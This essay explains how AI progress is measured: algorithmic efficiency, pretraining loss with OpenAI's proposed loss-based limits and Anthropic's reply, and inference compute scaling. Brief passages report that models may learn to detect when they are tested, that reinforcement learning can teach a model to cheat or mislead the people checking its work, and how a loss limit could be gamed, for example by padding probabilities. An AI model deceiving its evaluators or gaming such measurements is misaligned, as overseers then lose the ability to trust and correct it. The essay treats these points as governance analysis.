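*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches much lower figures. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The essay checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The essay splits this roughly into 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from running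 the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

The split between raw operations and algorithmic improvement is mostly guesswork, and it is easy to count the same gain twice. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving by about 4× a year, and his definition of a multiplier included running models more efficiently on the hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, and connecting them cuts the usable share of their speed from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. This 1.5× improvement already appears in the raw count as extra operations, so including it in the multiplier would count it twice.

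### What the rates imply after three years

Because the rates compound, small differences between estimates of them soon lead to large differences in effective compute. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a 10^26 FLOP model three years later. The costs use Heim and Koessler's rental price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and ignore any fall in chip prices.

| Progress per year | Over three years | Compute needed | Chip rental |
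|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $320,000 |
| 16× | 4,096× | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 |

If algorithms improve 3× a year, matching the model would still take a company with funding, but at 16× a hobbyist could afford it. At the faster rate, the run would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A regulator lowering a threshold each year to keep up with progress would have to choose between these rates.

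However, the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. Loss and benchmark scores can also improve at different rates. The 16× figure comes from only about two years of data, so extrapolating it three more years is speculative.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

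All these annual rates are based on the assumption that an improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues say they made this assumption because they had too little data to test it. The MIT study tested it, and its results suggest that the most important improvements increase effective compute by a much larger factor in large runs.

The researchers compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained both kinds of model on the same web text, at many small sizes up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found that the remainder fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers.

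Because the transformer's curve is steeper, its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To match an LSTM that used compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.28, which means it increases about 1.9 times with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

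The gain from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens also depends on scale. The study gives a formula for the compute saved by using the Chinchilla split instead of the one that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020. The formula gives almost no saving at 10^19 FLOP, which shows why the mistake in the earlier recommendation was easy to miss in small experiments. The saving rises to 1.8× at 10^21 FLOP, 7× at 10^23 and 46× at 10^25. The last figure is hypothetical, because a developer following the 2020 advice at that scale would have trained a model with about 6 trillion parameters on only 260 billion tokens.

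Most other innovations gave small gains that stayed about the same at every scale. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later refinements, including changes to the activation function and to how the model represents each token's position. Its loss curve was almost parallel to the modern transformer's. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains over the LSTM gives 21.7×, but the combined improvement was 7.9×.

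The study then extrapolates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. It estimates that methods had become about 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM at that scale:

- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a transformer that used the older split
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla split
- 2.6× from everything else, most of which is a 2× allowance for mixtures of experts, taken from other research

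On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, progress over the same period might be only about 20×. So a frontier company's methods would have become thousands of times more efficient, while those of a student with one graphics card would have improved much less.

The headline figure extrapolates several orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, so a small error in the slopes has a large effect. If the difference between the two exponents is wrong by 25% either way, the total could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×, even when the curves are fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The LSTM might also do better at large scale if someone tuned it as carefully as developers have tuned transformers.

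Scale also cannot explain all of the improvement in models. The Epoch AI review observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains that grow with the size of the training run.

### Which reference?

Scale dependence makes the effective-compute multiplier depend heavily on the choice of reference method. Suppose a company keeps its transformer recipe unchanged and trains a new model with ten times the compute. Effective compute rises tenfold when measured against the company's previous model, but about 24-fold when measured against an LSTM, which would need 10^(0.093/0.067) times as much compute to match the improvement. The LSTM comparison therefore shows an apparent 2.4-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the company's methods did not change.

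Historical estimates of the rate of progress that start in 2012 do something similar to using an LSTM as the reference, which nobody would do for a safety policy. The MIT study illustrates how the reference affects the result with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2× that of ordinary transformers.

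*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how much scale dependence affects the historical rate of algorithmic progress. It uses an earlier version of the MIT study, which put the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400×. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the same innovations give only 155×, and almost all of that gain comes from the switch to transformers. At this fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7.

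Forethought also doubts that mixtures of experts give a constant 2× gain. It cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP, with the gain still growing in both. If the gain does grow with compute, even more of the progress depends on scale.

Small experiments may give the wrong multiplier for a large run, which weakens one of the main arguments for effective compute. They can undervalue an algorithm, as a small test would have done with the transformer, or overvalue it. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Larger experiments would help, but few people outside the companies can pay for them. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers trying to sort algorithms by whether they depend on compute had to leave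 out full mixture-of-experts models because their budget was too small.

### Measuring more often

A company could avoid much of the problem by updating its reference frequently. Davidson (2026) makes this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, as part of a debate about whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips. The relevant rate for that debate is how fast methods improve while compute stays the same.

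In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3×. Some of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove this part, the company can test the 2026 methods at the old scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

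The two figures are fairly close because compute only tripled between the measurements. The bias is much worse when someone measures an old innovation after years of growth. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixtures of experts are worth 1.1× when researchers discover them and 4× after training runs have grown a thousandfold.

In the MIT study, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.28, where C is compute, so it increases by about 36% when compute triples and by a factor of about 7 when compute grows a thousandfold. The transformer was an unusually important change, so a typical year's improvements would probably have a smaller bias.

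Davidson guesses that companies measure progress this way every few months, and wants them to publish the data so that others can check. Even if the guess is right, frequent measurement establishes only the annual rate. Multiplying five yearly gains, each measured against the previous year's methods, does not give the amount of compute that the original methods would have needed. If later improvements work better at larger scales, the original methods would need more than the product suggests. A rule that refers to "4× the effective compute of the last model we tested" still works, because the reference is recent. But if a law set a fixed level of effective compute, someone would have to keep estimating how an increasingly obsolete method would perform in runs that nobody will carry out.

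## Pretraining loss: measuring how well a model predicts text

Companies usually estimate effective compute by comparing the losses of models trained with different methods. They could instead report the loss itself, which both larger training runs and better algorithms lower. This would avoid having to guess how an obsolete method would perform in an enormous run. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to agree on limits to development.

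### Calculating the loss

For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the true token after seeing only the tokens before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Someone gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token.

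Here is the calculation for an invented text of three tokens:

| Token | Probability of the true token | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 1.07 |

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". Here the perplexity is 2.9, which means the model did as well as if it had faced 2.9 equally likely options each time.

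Because the loss uses a logarithm, confident mistakes raise it sharply. A true token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a probability of zero makes the loss infinite. The model predicts each token from the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier. Mistakes therefore do not build up as they can in a long task, where an early error can ruin everything after it.

The tutorial *Measuring a Language Model* notes that these measures work for any model that predicts the next token, whatever its architecture. They do not apply directly to models such as BERT, which fill in gaps in a text.

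### Why prediction is compression

Any program that predicts the next token can also compress text using arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the true token, which has a width of 0.5 in the example above. It repeats the process within that slice for the second token, leaving a width of 0.05, and again for the third, leaving 0.04.

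To store the text, the coder writes down a binary number that lies inside the final slice. A narrower slice requires more digits. A slice of width 0.04 takes log₂(1/0.04), or about 4.6 bits, before rounding. To recover the text, another computer runs the same model, draws the same slices and checks at each step which one contains the number.

Good predictions leave a wide final slice, which makes the file short. The file's length in bits is almost exactly the total loss divided by ln 2, so a model with half the loss compresses the text to half the size. Conversely, a compressor that needs 3 bits for one continuation and 5 bits for another implicitly assigns the first four times the probability of the second.

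The file size excludes the model, which both computers need and which may be far larger than the text. A model could therefore "compress" a text to almost nothing by memorizing it during training, so researchers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training better compressors, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Almost any knowledge or skill can help with prediction. A model that can multiply can better predict what comes after "37 × 24 =", and one that understands a program can better predict its next line. Researchers therefore don't have to decide in advance which skills to look for.

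This generality matters to the proposal because Pachocki expects new abilities that nobody is testing for yet. In the main passage, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki predicts "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't say what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking models for bad behaviour to become less reliable, and models to get better at detecting when they are being tested.

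Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Perplexity would remain usable as a measure even if AI systems took over most of the research, since it depends only on the resulting model.

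OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes quoting the team behind that model, OpenAI's researchers considered this code their best test because they knew it was not on the internet. They joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all of the company's code. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because the code is private.

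GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 on this code and GPT-4.5 about 0.876, according to a Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the true token a probability of about 40% (the geometric mean), and the code would compress to 1.3 bits per token. At a loss of 0.70, the typical probability would be 50% and the compressed code about 23% smaller.

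### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fits two connected straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4o's loss to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and about sixteen months at the later one.

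The ratio of seven is not very precise, because a line with one bend has four adjustable numbers (the starting level, the two slopes and the date of the bend) and OpenAI published data on only 13 models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR now says the loss has been falling four to ten times as fast, depending on the fit.

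The change is even larger when measured in effective compute, because compute has diminishing returns. Under the 2020 scaling law, lowering a loss of 0.904 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times as much compute, while lowering it by 0.156 takes about 44 times as much. These figures are rough, because the law comes from much smaller models and a different kind of text. But no company can keep increasing its raw operations 44-fold each year, so much of the 0.156 fall probably came from better methods, a one-off jump in the size of training runs, or both.

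One possible explanation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI systems now help find better training methods. Don't Worry About the Vase treats the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread by a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained an even larger model within the next five or six months, since outsiders think the biggest runs take three to four months. The commenter does not claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

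According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and relied on post-training for 18 months of progress before fixing its pretraining problems. Pretraining loss would not have captured that progress, because the base model stayed the same.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose better methods and more chips would let a company lower its loss by 0.06 every year, but it keeps the same base model for two years, then trains new ones and catches up fully in the third. Its published loss stays flat at first, then falls by 0.18 in the third year, three times the underlying rate, without any speedup in research. After that, the decline should slow to 0.06 a year. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate for another year or two, catching up will become a much weaker explanation.

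Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, provides some evidence for both explanations. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had never levelled off in the same way. OpenAI's delay may therefore explain much of the sharp bend in its data, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster too.

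The bend could also be an artefact of measuring the loss on code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, so they might predict code much better without having improved as much on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's team measured the losses of 19 reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, which is some evidence against Ord's objection. But these were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and OpenAI may have shifted towards code more sharply than their developers did. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing losses on ordinary prose.

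Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. The plot would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, though it would not show whether OpenAI discovered those methods in 2026 or had found them earlier and held them back.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer treats "unbelievable" as a single token and another splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", a model using the second makes three predictions where a model using the first makes one. The last of the three is very easy, because hardly anything else can follow "unbeliev". Splitting text into more tokens therefore tends to lower the average loss per token, even if the model predicts the text as a whole no better.

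The usual solution is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, since this is the same for every tokenizer. Dividing by ln 2 as well gives the answer in bits:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of one million bytes:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 320,000 |
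| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Total loss | 225,000 | 240,000 |
| Size of the compressed file | 325,000 bits | 346,000 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.346 |

Company B's model has a much lower loss per token, but Company A's model predicts text better. B's model would match A's at a loss of 225,000 / 320,000, or about 0.70 per token. A limit of 0.70 per token would therefore stop Company B at a level of ability that Company A reached at 0.90.

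Davidmanheim raised this objection on the day OpenAI published its proposal. Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they were. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. The calculation is easy, but Davidmanheim thought that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave rivals to explain why it needed adjusting.

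A change of tokenizer can also distort comparisons within one company. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. That tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would look smaller than it was, and the later acceleration would look larger. A missing correction could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

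Even in bits per byte, results on different test texts are not comparable. Code full of standard phrases is easier to predict than a novel, so a company can get a lower figure by choosing easier text. For a fair comparison, companies would have to test their models on the same files, give them the same amount of preceding text and make sure no model had seen the files in training. A neutral body could keep a secret test set, but it would need access to each company's unreleased base models or would have to trust the companies with the files.

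### Low loss and wrong answers

Loss differs from accuracy. A 2026 proof established that a model can have low perplexity on a text without predicting it correctly. One reason is that loss is averaged over tokens. If a model gives the true token a probability of 0.99 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 0.001 in the remaining case, its loss is only 0.017, but the one token it got wrong might be the answer to a question that takes up the rest of the text.

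A model with a lower loss can also answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose one model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of ten yes-or-no questions. It gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. A second model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.1 on the last. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.24 because it assigned such high probabilities to the right answers on the other nine.

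This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use loss to certify that a model can do a particular task, but less so for Pachocki, who uses average loss over a fixed body of code to track general progress. Misleading cases can exist without being common, so experiments are needed to find out whether average loss tracks ability in practice.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve, which also falls over time. oaoage reports that each company measured loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. The slopes can also mislead, because with the tokenizers in the example above, the same improvement in bits per byte would look 28% larger in Company A's figures than in Company B's.

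Kaplan welcomes the publication of losses but sees three drawbacks in a limit based on them. First, the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has greatly improved models while hardly changing their loss. Measuring the loss of the finished model would not solve this, because reinforcement learning trains a model to produce successful answers rather than to predict ordinary text.

The second drawback, according to oaoage, is that a company can change the measured loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Under a limit, a company that wanted to keep training would want its loss to look high, and making a model look worse is easier than making it better. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

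A more practical trick would be to alter the model's output so that 20% of the probability always goes to a token that never occurs. Every other token would keep 80% of its probability, which adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.92, slightly worse than GPT-4o. The company could ignore the added token whenever it ran the model.

An auditor who could inspect the model would probably notice this. The auditor would find it harder to object if a company left certain kinds of code out of pretraining and taught them to the model afterwards, when the loss no longer counted. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a company could sabotage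 its score on a known dataset.

Third, a limit on loss could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. During such training, a model can score well by cheating or misleading the people who check its work. The limit might therefore make models harder to monitor, even though it is meant to give researchers time to improve their monitoring.

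Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among the 19 open-weight models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and would slow it less if they moved researchers and chips from pretraining to post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to those companies, but points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

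Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting what companies train while leaving their research alone. They would keep discovering better algorithms during the pause and could use them all at once when it ended or when a rival stole them. A mild version of this may already have happened in 2026, if gw is right that OpenAI's loss reflected two years of research all at once.

Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so a limit could also cover reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track models' overall capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

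## Counting the computation spent when a model is used

A limit on training would not stop anyone from running an existing model for longer, which often gives better results. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so anyone who knows the model's size can easily estimate the computation used.

### Ways to use more inference compute

The simplest way to use more computation when running a model is to let it reason for longer before it answers. It can then break a problem into steps, find mistakes and start again. An agent, which is a model that can run code and use other tools, may work like this for hours.

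Another way is to run the model many times on the same problem and keep an answer that passes a check. This suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

In search, the checking starts before the answer is complete. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring program discards the bad ones, and the model continues from the rest. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 (2^10) tries, so solving the problem by repeated attempts takes about 10,000 steps on average. If a program can check each step immediately, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total. Few real problems have a program that can check unfinished work this well.

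Developers can also run a team of agents, which divide up a problem, try different approaches and tell one another what they find.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, 10 attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 300 give 95%. With p = 0.01%, reaching 63% takes 10,000 attempts.

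These figures are only useful if someone can recognise the correct answer. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. If p = 1%, about as many wrong answers as correct ones pass the check, so the first answer to pass is wrong about half the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't change that. More attempts also don't help if p is zero, for instance because the model lacks a fact it needs.

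The formula implies that the chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially. But when researchers tested models on a set of mathematics problems, the average results improved much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute this to the mix of easy and hard problems.

The simplest case is a set of problems whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

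∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

After nine attempts per problem, 10% of the problems remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts, 1% do. The model soon solves the easy problems, so the remaining ones are increasingly those it has only a tiny chance of solving on any single attempt.

More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate after k attempts eventually falls as k^−b. A small b means many problems are nearly impossible for the model. With b = 0.5, reducing failures tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts, and with b = 0.25 it takes 10,000 times as many.

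Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems, using small open models that made up to 10,000 attempts at each. The failure rate fell exponentially on individual problems, while the average followed a power law. They also found a way to forecast the average from fewer attempts, by estimating the spread of p. In tests on artificial data, this method matched the accuracy of the usual one with 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

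### Ability as a curve

If success depends on how many tokens a model can use, a test with one fixed token budget measures only one point on the curve of success against tokens used. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argues that testers should report the whole curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

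AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with the security company Irregular. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

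In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) then tried larger budgets in other fields. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. When a run grew too long for a model's working memory, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
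|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

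The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small because the usual budgets are already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench is a real exception, because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

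The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run and the run counted as a success if any was correct. Some runs included feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. Someone who uses a model without a good checker would therefore gain less than the curves show.

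The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's "80% time horizon" on hacking tasks, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Over the past year, the horizon's growth trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

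A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, reports no plateau in performance on two simulated attacks as inference compute grew. In later tests by McFadyen and colleagues, two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones. The oldest seemed unable to get further, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

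### Brute force on a logarithmic chart

Charts of these results usually have a logarithmic axis for compute, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that this can make gains from brute force look like gains in skill. A straight rising line on such a chart means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last, even though the line looks like steady progress. Running an old model repeatedly can produce a similar line.

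Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3, which scored up to 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, compared with 32% for o1 a few months earlier. OpenAI had trained o3 specifically for these puzzles, and its best result used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. That result cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. Ord estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. He therefore saw the result as a preview of what would be affordable in 2030, rather than as a few months of progress.

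Costs may be falling faster than that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, which would shorten the wait to three or four years. For example, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the total cost.

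Ord would be more impressed by a curve that rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score, with old and new models tested at overlapping budgets. AISI's newer results partly meet this standard, because successive models were given the same tools and budgets, and newer models generally gained more from extra tokens. But the same number of tokens can require different amounts of computation, because a larger model uses more FLOP per token.

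### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of the most striking uses of inference compute so far. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a smooth force can make an initially smooth fluid reach unbounded speeds in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the project began. Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

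OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer and blogger, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

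The total number of operations may be small. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if the model has a trillion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 3% of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The agents also read a lot of text, including one another's messages. If they read ten times as many tokens as they wrote, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

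OpenAI coordinated the agents' work rather than just having them make 10,000 independent attempts. It gave different groups different versions of the problem. About 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours, and staff gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to combine the best ideas from different groups, and switched to a better version of the model partway through. OpenAI's account doesn't include a result for an older model with the same budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the new model.

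### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can often reach the same performance with less training compute by using more inference compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a 2023 rule of thumb from Villalobos and Atkinson, also of Epoch AI, that each technique they studied could reduce one kind of compute by a factor of about 10 in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of 10. They expected that up to a million times more inference compute could be useful on tasks whose solutions are easy to check.

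Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that ten times more inference compute improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. He cites the 2023 study for this, so his estimate is not independent evidence.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, gives a newer estimate based on public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the leading models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training computation by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

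Making up for less training compute by using more compute when the model runs takes a smaller increase in operations than in tokens, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token. Under the Chinchilla split, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so using 14 to 25 times as many tokens would take only about 5 to 8 times as many operations.

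No single rate applies to every task. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model released with it. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench.

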